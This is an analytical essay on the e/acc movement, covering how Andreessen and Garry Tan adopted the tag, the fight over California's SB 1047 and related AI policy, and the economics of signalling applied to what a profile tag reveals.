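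E/accs and AI safety researchers also had a serious disagreement about how people learn to control a new technology. Asparouhova describes AI safety researchers as following the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding harm ahead of acting, while e/accs argue that people learn only by doing. The e/acc argument works well for faults that engineers can find and repair after a product is in use. It is much weaker for the danger in the extinction statement, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. A supporter of e/acc can answer that this danger is speculative while the harm from delaying useful technology is certain. The dispute then depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

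### Andreessen and the OpenAI weekend

Andreessen published *AI Will Save the World* (2023) a week after the extinction statement and three months before the first dated report of his tag. In it, he described the idea of software deciding to murder the human race as something out of the movies. One section is titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", after an economic account of Prohibition in which preachers supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and smugglers supported it because it was good for business.

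According to Fortune (2023), he held that companies should be free to build AI as quickly and aggressively as they wish, but should not be allowed to achieve regulatory capture, in which wealthy companies design rules that only they can meet. The article added that Altman also claimed to oppose regulatory capture, although he had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability.

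Altman had signed the extinction statement and asked for licensing, which made him an unlikely hero for e/acc. Andreessen nevertheless posted "E/acc!" the day after the board removed Altman. He also reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the head of a Michigan company called General Fabrication, telling "Doomer people" that they had used their chance on "this ridiculous stunt" and could expect to be unwelcome in polite company. Lichtenberg took Andreessen's activity as confirmation that he saw the dispute as accelerationists against doomers.

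That was a confident view to take so early. Lichtenberg wrote two days after the dismissal, when the board's exact reasons were still not public, though several reports pointed to worries about AI's dangers. A repost is also weaker evidence of someone's opinion than a post in his own words.

The reaction is still informative, because no government was involved in the dismissal. The board of a non-profit had removed the chief executive of a company it controlled. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the board, and the non-profit to become an ordinary corporation. Together with Beff Jezos's advice about choosing boards, this suggests that e/acc objected to anyone, regulator or not, who could slow a laboratory down in the name of safety.

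### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a political programme for their firm. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to start-ups, which they call "Little Tech" in contrast to the large, established companies of Big Tech. In their account, a company fights its way to a dominant position and then lobbies for "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers can't get over. The resulting monopolies stop improving, growth slows, and politics becomes a fight in which one group gains only what another loses. Andreessen had made the last part of this argument in the March 2023 Twitter Space, when Verdon told him it was e/acc.

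The programme differs from e/acc on the role of the state. E/acc's founders had argued that officials can't steer a complex economy well. Andreessen and Horowitz credit long-term government investment in research for part of America's success. They want policies to rebuild manufacturing, contracts for new military suppliers, more skilled immigration and support for nuclear power. They also want a government-wide effort to help American technology companies against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU".

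Little of the text is about AI. The two men complain that regulators are being allowed to treat AI as they had treated blockchain companies, with investigations, prosecutions and threats. They don't mention e/acc, doomers, extinction or alignment. The document shows that Andreessen wanted fewer obstacles for small companies, but not whether he thought AI was dangerous.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was more specific in later statements. In November 2024, Microsoft published *AI for startups*, and a16z's piece of the same title connects the subject to the Little Tech Agenda. The association with Microsoft was odd, because a16z had just accused established businesses of trying to strangle start-ups. Microsoft's *AI for startups* states that "Regulation should be implemented only if its benefits outweigh its costs", and that laws should focus on bad actors who misuse AI. In a16z's podcast *The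 Little Tech Agenda for AI*, two of the firm's policy staff sum up the idea with the slogan "Regulate use, not development".

The slogan bears directly on safety. If the main danger is that criminals will use AI for fraud or hacking, a law against misuse punishes the right people. The pause letter warned of danger from the systems themselves, and if that is the main danger, a law that applies only after someone misuses a model comes too late. Andreessen's firm would accept some regulation, but not the kind the letter's signatories thought most necessary.

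### Garry Tan and California's safety bill

Tan answered questions about AI law before a Washington audience on 22 May 2024, as transcribed in the Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024). Much of what he said would have surprised anyone who knew him only by his tag. He said that "regulation is likely necessary". He was "overall supportive" of the work at NIST, the federal institute that writes technical standards, and thought large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI were "probably on the right track". He recommended Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, as someone thoughtful. He also accepted that AI probably brought risks of bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

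Tan also approved of AI laboratories that are public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as to profit. Sacks had wanted OpenAI to move in the other direction. Tan added that Y Combinator had turned down start-ups because it thought their products would be bad for society. His position differed considerably from that of the anonymous e/acc supporter who told readers to "just build".

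He said the "bad version" of regulation included some of the bills then before California's legislature, among them proposals from San Francisco. He feared that lawmakers trying to address "a sci-fi concern" would leave the market to a few dominant models, whose owners could charge everyone else for access. He would rather have a thousand companies worth a billion dollars each than a handful worth a trillion. His position is closer to e/acc's argument that rules reduce variety than to its enthusiasm for speed.

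The interview is imperfect evidence for two reasons. Tan was in Washington to win lawmakers' attention and had a meeting with Senator Elizabeth Warren later that day, so he had good reason to sound moderate. He was also speaking about half a year after the last dated report of his tag. The interview shows what someone who had chosen the tag could believe, but his opinions may have shifted since he chose it.

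A month later, Y Combinator took a position on Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to evaluate the models for safety before release, take precautions against catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024).

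Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, reported that more than 140 founders of AI start-ups had signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the letter, whose signatories argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". They thought the shutdown requirement would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. They also warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and asked for "a more balanced approach".

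The warning about jail was wrong. It was based on a requirement that developers certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, explained that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. He also pointed to an amendment that ended the shutdown duty once a model left its developer's possession.

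Wiener had more sympathy for another of Y Combinator's objections, that a fixed number of operations might be a poor guide to how dangerous future models would be. He replied that a state body could change the number after 2027, and that Biden's executive order used the same number. Tan had praised large parts of that order a month earlier because officials had avoided being "prescriptive". He therefore probably objected less to how the bill chose which models to watch than to its duties and penalties.

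It is hard to know how much regulation Tan would have accepted. He backed a standards institute and parts of an executive order, but his firm, Y Combinator, opposed the bill that carried penalties. Wiener complained that Y Combinator had still not sent him a detailed proposal, although it was among the first organisations he had consulted in 2023.

Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Its formal reply, a16z (2024), called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "a laudable goal" but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. This language was much more polite than "doomer". The firm's public campaign was less careful, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of the firm. He points out in *Lies and deception* that the firm claimed developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for certain dangerous purposes,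 when the bill asked only for "reasonable assurance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Do safety advocates serve the incumbents?

Both firms argued that the bill would threaten small companies and benefit the market leaders. This suspicion predated the bill. Asparouhova mentions onlookers who thought that large laboratories were courting government in order to capture it, and Altman's support for licensing made this plausible. A rich laboratory can pay for lawyers and safety tests far more easily than a company with six employees.

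Safety advocates reply that their proposals would have applied mainly to the largest labs. Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", and that he had added the $100 million threshold to exclude start-ups. He also noted that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary law. The pause letter's proposal would likewise have affected the leading labs first, since few others could train anything more powerful than GPT-4.

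The large companies' behaviour supports this answer. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, written while the bill was in committee, found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Google opposed it unless legislators amended it, Meta had "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other main developers either lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, though Transformer warns that a member doesn't necessarily share all of its group's positions. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, so they weren't simply speaking for outsiders.

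Some safety advocates were in open conflict with the AI labs. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. In June 2024, he and over a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for stronger whistleblower protections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were serving incumbents.

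This is a good answer to the charge that safety advocates are working for large companies, but a less complete answer to the charge that their laws would help those companies anyway. The preachers in the story about Prohibition were sincere, and the smugglers still profited. A start-up that builds its product on a free model from Meta could suffer if Meta stopped releasing such models for fear of being sued, even though the bill placed no duty on the start-up. Wiener's amendment dealt with the shutdown requirement, but Meta would still have faced a possible lawsuit if it skipped the safety work and a catastrophe followed. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody found out whether the risk of a lawsuit would have changed what Meta released.

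### Three European founders

Opinions varied at least as much in Europe. Smith interviewed Arturo de Pablo, Peadar Coyle and Erik Kannike in December 2023, when the European Union was completing its AI Act, a general law on AI systems.

| Founder | On the EU's AI rules | On AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Arturo de Pablo, Madrid | "complete nonsense" | People will find out how to control the technology after they have built it |
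| Peadar Coyle, London | No view reported | There is too much "doomerism", and technology can help with problems such as climate change |
| Erik Kannike, Estonia | They bring "regulatory clarity on how to behave" | Data privacy matters; no view reported on catastrophe |

De Pablo's remarks are the closest to the movement's rhetoric. He summarised e/acc as "Don't think about regulation, don't think about safety." He thought that nobody could stop the creation of more powerful models, whatever the law said, which would make regulation mostly futile. He also made the separate complaint that regulation does harm, saying that Europe was halting AI's momentum by trying to regulate it.

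Coyle was more concerned with attitudes than laws. He asked why people should treat large technology companies differently from General Electric in the 1980s or Ford in the 1950s and 1960s, and admitted the question had "a wee bit of 'whataboutism'" in it. Ford is an awkward example because Congress passed a federal car-safety law in 1966. Coyle was also defending the companies that Andreessen and Horowitz would soon accuse of crushing start-ups.

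Kannike, who was promoting the variant eu/acc, considered thorough regulation one of Europe's strengths. He said that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, makes founders spend more time thinking about how they store personal information, and that "in the end, that's a good thing". He wanted faster progress through more nuclear power, digital public services and easier access to capital, none of which requires repealing the AI Act.

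Smith concluded from these differences that Andreessen's vision might never take hold in Europe the way it could in Silicon Valley. But Tan's remarks in Washington were closer to Kannike's than to de Pablo's, so the division wasn't simply between Europe and California.

### Alignment work and the left-right poll

E/acc's founders denied that they opposed all safety research. According to The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord both repeatedly said they supported alignment, the part of that research concerned with making AI systems act in line with human aims and welfare. Bayeslord said he didn't want to see another tweet claiming otherwise, because "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". He also said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

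The statement counts against the simplest reading of the tag, that its owner didn't care whether AI was safe. Bayeslord and Jezos invented the movement, so their account of what it stands for deserves some weight. Their position also makes commercial sense, since nobody wants to buy a product that doesn't do what it should.

But "reliability engineering" covers less than alignment does. An engineer makes a system reliable by finding its failures and correcting them. Many alignment researchers worry that a system could pass its tests and later pursue aims its makers never intended. Bayeslord endorsed the part of alignment work that suits learning by doing and, in the same post, ridiculed the people most worried about the rest. If people misunderstood the founders, that is understandable, because the group first came together by mocking AI safety.

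De Pablo's "don't think about safety" shows that the jokes influenced some supporters more than the clarification did. In a Twitter Space in March 2023, the musician Grimes had told e/acc's founders, "You are freaking people out". She thought their way of talking was alarming non-profits and leading people to campaign for the government regulation that e/acc opposed.

The founders also denied that the movement belonged to the political right. Asparouhova cites a Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists identified about evenly as left and right. She calls the poll informal but perhaps meaningful, because the movement was small and close-knit. Jezos said that the old culture war had been between left and right, and that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death".

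The poll is weak evidence. People chose whether to answer it, and Asparouhova doesn't report how many did or how they interpreted the two words. A libertarian who supports gay marriage and opposes most business regulation might have picked either one. We also can't tell what someone thinks about a particular AI law from their general politics.

The result is still believable. Tan is a Democrat who wants more housing built in San Francisco, and in Washington he said Y Combinator was working with politicians as far apart as Warren and J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator. Whatever they later spent on elections, Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that they would support or oppose politicians regardless of party. People with such different politics can share Jezos's slogan because it omits most of what they disagree about. But it excludes anyone who favors economic growth and also wants AI laboratories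 to move more carefully, which was roughly Wiener's position.

### What could a reader infer from the tag?

Someone who saw "e/acc" in a profile in late 2023 could fairly assume that the profile's owner opposed a pause in AI development and didn't think the risk of extinction justified one. The founders' statements and Andreessen's essay fit this, as does Tan's interview, though it was moderate. It was also a good guess, but a less safe one, that the owner would rather punish people who misuse AI than place duties on model developers. These inferences rest mainly on the movement's founders and two investors who often speak in public, and less famous people with the tag may have had more varied views.

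The tag was a poor guide to whether its owner wanted no AI law or a lighter one. It also didn't show whether they valued technical safety work, how they voted, or what they thought the government should do about the largest technology companies. Andreessen and Tan had different worries about these companies. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that regulators were stopping large companies from buying start-ups. Such purchases are profitable for a venture capital firm but make the large companies larger. Tan talked mostly about the danger of closed platforms, such as Apple's Siri, on which outside developers can build very little.

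When they addressed lawmakers in 2024, Tan and Andreessen used the label "little tech" instead of "e/acc". Tan used it in an interview in Washington six weeks before Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda under that name, and neither the interview nor the agenda contains the word "e/acc". "Little tech" was more useful in politics because a senator who worried about AI could still support small companies.

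## How far can the tag be read as a commitment?

Andreessen and Tan could switch from "e/acc" to "little tech" in front of lawmakers because the tag had never committed them to anything. Anyone could add it to a profile without signing a pledge or paying a fee. Readers may still learn something from the tag, as they do from a stranger's directions to the station. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when a reader should believe such a message.

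### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can pick out productive workers before seeing them work. In his numerical example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in the other is worth 2. The employer can't see which group a worker is in but can see how much education the worker has. A level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Education adds nothing to anyone's output.

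Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms the employer's belief about education.

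This works because education costs the two groups different amounts, counting time and what Spence calls "psychic" costs as well as money. If the costs were equal, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, however high the costs were. Typing "e/acc" takes almost no effort or money for anyone. By Spence's reasoning, the tag can therefore separate believers from others only if its consequences are worse for people who don't mean it.

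*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that messages that cost nothing to send, which economists call cheap talk, can still convey coarse information. They are more informative when the two sides want similar things. In an example from *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), an official knows how much a public project needs and always wants slightly more spent on it than the person who sets the budget does. The budget-setter can't trust an exact figure, because the official would inflate it. But "large" or "small" may be believable, because an official who called a small project large would get far more than even he wants.

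Cheap talk conveys no information when every sender wants the same response. All job applicants want the higher wage, so they would all call themselves productive if that were enough to get it. The employer would then ignore the claim, an outcome economists call "babbling".

The value of the tag therefore depends on who is reading it. Mother Jones suggests that people used it to show potential bosses and investors that they are vaguely transgressive and "get it". If investors favoured the tag, nearly every founder who needed money would have had a reason to add it, whatever they thought about AI, so investors would probably have learned little from it. There is no evidence that Andreessen's or Tan's firm chose companies based on the tag.

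When a founder uses the tag to find friends or a co-founder, it can be believable even though anyone can add it. Someone who fears advanced AI doesn't want invitations to e/acc parties or a business partner who mocks that fear, and so has little reason to use the tag.

### What could the tag cost its owner?

Displaying the tag carried a small risk. An engineer worried about AI might turn down a job with a founder who displayed it, and a cautious business partner might stay away. The tag could also harm its owner's reputation among people who work on AI safety. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled communication in which misreporting has a cost. As that cost becomes small, his model comes arbitrarily close to ordinary cheap talk.

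No published report appears to describe a founder who lost a hire or a partner because of the tag, so such losses are plausible but undocumented. The best indirect evidence is that early supporters at large technology companies used pseudonyms, which suggests they expected some harm from being known as e/acc.

The discomfort of displaying the tag would also have varied between people. A founder who disliked the movement would have felt foolish displaying its name and might have had to explain it to friends in AI safety. Sincere believers and founders with no strong views would have felt little discomfort. By Spence's test, then, the tag could distinguish e/acc's opponents from everyone else, but it was a poor way to tell believers from the indifferent.

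Andreessen's and Tan's tags deserve somewhat more belief than a stranger's, because founders follow both men for years and would notice if either displayed one view and funded the opposite. Spence remarks that a reputation for reliable signals does for prominent people in a market what signalling costs do for job applicants, who are less prominent.

Anyone can also delete the tag in seconds, while a degree stays on a person's record, so adding the tag in 2023 committed nobody to anything in 2024. Keeping a label after it becomes embarrassing is better evidence of belief than adding it while it is fashionable. When Eady and colleagues tracked partisan words in profiles after the attack on the Capitol, the Republicans who kept theirs were accepting a downside that hadn't existed a month earlier.

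### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 out of 1,000 founders oppose an AI bill. If 60% of these opponents and 20% of the other 700 founders have the tag, then 180 opponents and 140 others have it. So 56% of founders with the tag oppose the bill, well above the 30% among all founders, but a reader who took every tag as opposition to the bill would still be wrong 44% of the time.

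Now suppose the tag becomes fashionable, and 50% of the other founders, or 350 people, add it. The same 180 opponents still have it, so the probability that a founder with the tag opposes the bill falls to 180 out of 530, or 34%, which is barely above the original 30%. A reader now learns less from the tag, even though the opponents haven't changed their behaviour.

How much the tag changes the odds depends on the ratio between the two rates. In the first case, opponents are three times as likely as the others to have the tag (60% against 20%). Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by three gives 9 to 7, or a probability of 56%. In the second case, the ratio is only 1.2, so the odds become 3.6 to 7, or 34%. If the two rates were equal, the tag would not change the odds at all.

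A missing tag is informative too. In the first case, 18% of founders without it oppose the bill, and in the second, 26% do. Nobody seems to have surveyed founders to find the real rates. Interviews with keen supporters can't provide them, because the calculation also depends on how many people have the tag without sharing the view.

### Irony and mockery

E/acc's humour probably raised that number. The movement's first post was partly a joke, and its best-known account, Beff Jezos, stayed in character. At an e/acc panel that Tan co-hosted in September 2023, Jezos appeared on screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar, Mother Jones reports. After Forbes identified Guillaume Verdon as the person behind the account, he called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified", according to Santiago Cortés. If one of the founders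 was exaggerating for effect, it was even harder for readers to tell how seriously a follower meant the tag.

Irony also makes a label less risky to display, because its owner can call it a joke if challenged. Maxwell Foley, who writes for the group newsletter Harmless AI, told Mother Jones that many people in technology treat philosophical concepts "almost as toys". He saw e/acc largely as a way for them to network. Foley may not have been entirely serious himself, since he had asked the magazine to describe him as a "community ambassador" for "corporate surrealism".

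Tan's hosting of the panel is better evidence of his interest than his tag was. Hosting takes an evening and links the host to whatever the guests say, and unlike a tag, it can't be deleted afterwards.

Other Twitter users made fun of the tag itself. Besides the joke about "pronouns for tech people", one compared its users to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders". In September 2023 another asked, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". All of these jokes present the tag as a fashion in self-description that people adopt and vary for fun.

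Ridicule could have made the tag a more reliable sign of belief by embarrassing people who only half meant it into deleting it. But e/acc's supporters enjoyed provoking people, so ridicule may have been part of the appeal for some of them. The tag kept spreading in the second half of 2023, so ridicule can't have put everyone off.

### What eu/acc and d/acc kept and changed

A sub-label such as "eu/acc" gives readers a more exact idea of what its owner thinks, but it makes the plain tag harder to interpret. A founder with "e/acc" may have rejected eu/acc's friendlier view of regulation or may never have heard of it. Santiago Cortés thought new terms kept appearing without much change to the core ideas. This criticism is reasonable for some variants but not for d/acc.

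With eu/acc, Erik Kannike kept e/acc's faith in technology and startups but changed its attitude to law, wanting what Smith calls "smarter regulation". The difference was one of degree, since Kannike thought there was plenty to improve in how Europe had implemented its data-protection law.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made much larger changes in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto that ran to about 10,000 words, Fortune (2023) reported. Buterin keeps e/acc's view that technology does enormous good and that delay does serious harm. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, in which the two world wars were only dips. He also agrees with e/acc's supporters that America's drug regulator is far too slow to approve treatments.

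He disagrees with them about whether the market can set the direction of technology. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar power improved because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on it and governments to fund it. He credits neither to the "techno-capital machine". He wants people to choose technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure operating systems. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

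Buterin also takes seriously the fear of AI that e/acc's founders had mocked. He describes AI as a new type of mind that could overtake humans, and cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated, on average, a 5–10% chance that it will kill everyone. He is almost as wary of safety plans that put a small group in charge. In nine small polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers aren't a representative sample of the public, but the polls show that people can distrust both rapid AI development and central control.

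Vitalik Buterin called d/acc a "subspecies of e/acc", but he also told effective altruists that it was a new name for their idea of differential technology development. Someone with "d/acc" in a profile could therefore have come from either side of the dispute between e/acc and effective altruism.

The distance from e/acc was even clearer a year later. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) repeated his enthusiasm for technology and his caution about superintelligent AI. He proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, according to ChainCatcher (2025), a crypto news site. He also proposed a mechanism in industrial hardware for a global "soft pause", which could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. An e/acc founder and a d/acc founder might agree about drug approvals, but such a pause is close to the opposite of what e/acc wanted for AI.

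### Business interest dressed as philosophy

In Citation Needed, Molly White questions the motives behind Silicon Valley's philosophies. She finds it suspicious that they all "happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy", and asks which billionaires have adopted one and then found their own fortunes indefensible. Her main example is Andreessen. A philosophy that condemned anyone who slowed technology down suited him very well, because by late 2023 technology workers were organising, his firm's investments in crypto had damaged its reputation, and legislators were considering new limits on the industry.

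Mother Jones similarly charges that e/acc's promoters care less about coherent ideas than about "a moral justification for getting ridiculously rich". It quotes a Beff Jezos post calling charity a waste and advising people to invest in inspiring start-ups instead. Andreessen claimed that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic", a convenient view for a venture capitalist because it counts the work he already does for a living as philanthropy.

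Financial interest and sincere belief often coincide, and the belief may have come first. Someone who thinks technology is the main source of human progress has a good reason to work in technology, and will then profit when people build more of it. A person's motive also doesn't determine whether their argument is right. Drug approvals may be too slow even if investors would gain from faster ones. Buterin has interests too, since blockchains are among the defensive technologies he recommends. Dismissing every view held by someone with a financial stake would exclude nearly everyone who knows the industry well.

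Buterin also offers a kinder explanation of e/acc's appeal. AI safety's main message to developers seemed to be "you should just stop", while e/acc's message was that they were already heroes. Developers could sincerely believe this because it was pleasant to hear. A founder might sincerely hold a view that he would have examined harder if it had cost him money, so White could be right about what made e/acc attractive even if its supporters were sincere.

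White's question about billionaires is a stronger criticism of effective altruism than of e/acc. Rich effective altruists are supposed to give money away, so one who keeps it all is failing by the movement's own standard. White concedes that some members do donate a large part of their earnings and live modestly. Rich e/acc followers are supposed to put their money into companies. A sincere billionaire and a cynical one would both do this, so their fortunes are no evidence either way. White could fairly answer that this is what is wrong with e/acc, because its richest followers don't have to give anything up and so never get the chance to prove they mean it.

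### Evidence that could tell them apart

Useful evidence has to come from cases where e/acc's principles conflicted with an adopter's financial interests. Licensing rules that kept out OpenAI's competitors might have raised the value of the stakes that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator held in OpenAI, yet Andreessen and Tan both opposed rules that would protect the leading laboratories. This is only slight evidence of principle, because both firms also own many small companies that such rules could hurt. It would be much stronger evidence if an investor with nearly all his money in one leading laboratory still opposed licensing, or if an investor welcomed a free AI model that undercut a company he owned.

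The timing of people's views is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems. Andreessen held his views before the tag existed, but he was already a venture capitalist when he wrote his 2020 essay. Verdon gave up far more by leaving Google than he would have by editing a profile, but he then founded a company, so he stood to gain if he was right. His departure shows confidence in the technology, but not whether he would want it to advance faster if he stood to lose by it.

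Researchers could track many profiles daily, as Eady and colleagues did, and match them with investment records to see whether people deleted the tag after selling their AI holdings. They could also compare investors with people who had no money in AI. If both groups added the tag at similar rates and held similar views about AI laws, financial interest would explain less than White supposes. Researchers would need to choose the second group carefully, because an engineer with no AI shares might still have added the tag hoping to be hired by someone who had them.

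## What did well-known adopters do for the movement's reach and standing, and did the tag last?

A tag in a profile can spread a movement's name whether or not the person using it believes in the movement. In 2022 nobody famous was using the e/acc tag. When Beff Jezos announced e/acc that May, some replies were friendly, but the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was by then "just a buzzword". The New Atlantis reports that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the technology industry, called the people behind e/acc "absolutely bonkers". The press seems not to have covered the movement in 2022.

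Roose first heard of e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissed it as "a fringe novelty", the work of bored tech workers who talked philosophy late at night. He says he began to take it more seriously a few months later, when Andreessen and other prominent people started appearing in the group's Twitter Spaces and saying they believed in it too.

The tag became news in the summer of 2023. An old revision of Wikipedia's article *Effective accelerationism* cites a Business Insider report of 28 July about technology leaders with e/acc in their profiles. About six weeks later, The Irish Times reported Andreessen's and Tan's tags and called e/acc the "latest obscure philosophy" to attract the industry's elite. The tag was convenient for reporters because the movement had no office or named leader, and any reader could check Andreessen's profile.

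### Patron saints, a party and a boardroom

Andreessen's manifesto of 16 October did more for the founders than his tag had. It ends with a list of "patron saints of techno-optimism" that includes the accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. According to Spider's Web, a Polish technology site, the other names range from Nietzsche to John Galt, the fictional hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Readers could learn from the tag only that a movement existed, but the list gave them accounts to follow, although the public still didn't know who ran them.

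The press quickly identified Andreessen with the movement. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called his essay an "effective-accelerationist manifesto" the day after it came out. Meyer described it as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, much of it spent attacking opponents. He liked the promised abundance but thought Andreessen had lumped moderate ideas such as risk management together with outright hostility to technology.

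On a Monday night in November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer event in San Francisco, hundreds of people filled a nearby three-storey nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". A banner read "Accelerate or Die", and another sign showed the motto "Come and Take It" beside a diagram of a neural network. Roose described the party in his column as a "coming-out bash" for e/acc. On 10 November the German national newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published an article on the movement headlined "Ihr Gott ist die KI" ("Their god is AI").

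A week later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Lichtenberg used Andreessen's "E/acc!" post to explain the movement to Fortune's readers. He traced the conflict at OpenAI to its founding as a non-profit, partly in response to Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind the year before. The dispute was therefore much older than e/acc, but Andreessen's post that weekend made the word a name for one side of it.

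### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

In early December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, then 31 and running the AI hardware start-up Extropic. Roose thought this made the movement somewhat less mysterious but didn't dampen its followers' enthusiasm. Verdon declined to talk to Roose that week, but by the end of the month he had appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he said he wanted a "viral optimistic movement", according to Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024).

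The only known follower count for his account from those months is 67,100, which Santiago Cortés gave just after the Forbes article. One count isn't enough to separate the followers gained after Andreessen's tag from those gained after the manifesto or after the Forbes article.

Andreessen's audience was probably many times larger. An early 2026 copy of LunarCrush, which tracks social media accounts, lists him with 2.1 million followers. The same figure appears on his 2022 posts, so the site seems to apply its latest count to old posts. He may have had considerably fewer followers in 2023.

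### Whom did reporters use to introduce e/acc?

Eight reports from September 2023 to the following winter show how reporters used the famous adopters.

| Report | Date | Introduces e/acc through | Role of the famous adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times | 7 September 2023 | Andreessen and Tan | Their tags are the main example |
| Meyer | 17 October 2023 | Andreessen | His manifesto is the subject |
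| Lichtenberg | 19 November 2023 | Andreessen | His "E/acc!" post is the example |
| Santiago Cortés | Early December 2023 | Beff Jezos | Andreessen's and Tan's tags show how far the idea had spread |
| Roose | December 2023 | The party, then the founders | Andreessen and Tan show why the movement mattered |
| Smith | 14 December 2023 | Andreessen | Smith credits him with inspiring the movement |
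| Business Insider | 5 January 2024 | Beff Jezos | Andreessen and Tan are prominent converts |
| The New Atlantis | Winter 2024 | Beff Jezos | Andreessen and Tan are among five people whose attention it caught |

Andreessen appears in all eight reports, and four of them introduce the movement through him. Three of those four came out before Forbes identified Verdon, and no report from before then starts with the founders. Of the later reports, only Smith's introduces the movement through Andreessen. Eight reports are a small sample, and they probably overrepresent articles about famous people. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone with a pseudonym and a cartoon avatar is hard to profile. Reporters relied on a well-known investor until Forbes gave them a physicist with a name, a career and a company.

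More recent articles also tend to start with Verdon. In September 2026, the Spanish technology site Xataka began its article on e/acc with anonymous accounts and Verdon before turning to Andreessen's firm. A month later, *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*, a blog post on the site of the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, presented Verdon as the face of one of the age's most influential ideologies. Andreessen and Tan helped reporters explain the movement for a few months, but reporters needed them less after that.

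### How Andreessen became its inspiration

Smith's article for Sifted is the clearest case of a famous adopter getting credit in place of the founders. It credits the manifesto with inspiring the subculture, but the founders had published their own principles fifteen months before the manifesto. The article doesn't mention Verdon, Beff Jezos or Bayeslord, although Smith wrote it about two weeks after Forbes had named Verdon.

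The manifesto could have corrected him. Smith quotes its heading, "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", and the list under that heading includes both founders' accounts.

The mistake affected the rest of the article. Smith describes Erik Kannike's eu/acc as a new version of "Andreessen's techno-optimist movement", although Kannike had taken the name from e/acc. The article also treats the question of whether e/acc suits Europe as one of whether an American investor's vision does. A founder in Madrid or Tallinn who learned of e/acc from this article would have thought it was a venture capitalist's programme and known nothing of its physics or its late-night origins.

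Smith was partly right about the people he interviewed, since some European supporters probably did come to the movement through Andreessen's manifesto. Peadar Coyle told Smith that the manifesto was attractive partly because Andreessen is "a very famous tech luminary". But Smith was wrong to treat the manifesto as the movement's origin.

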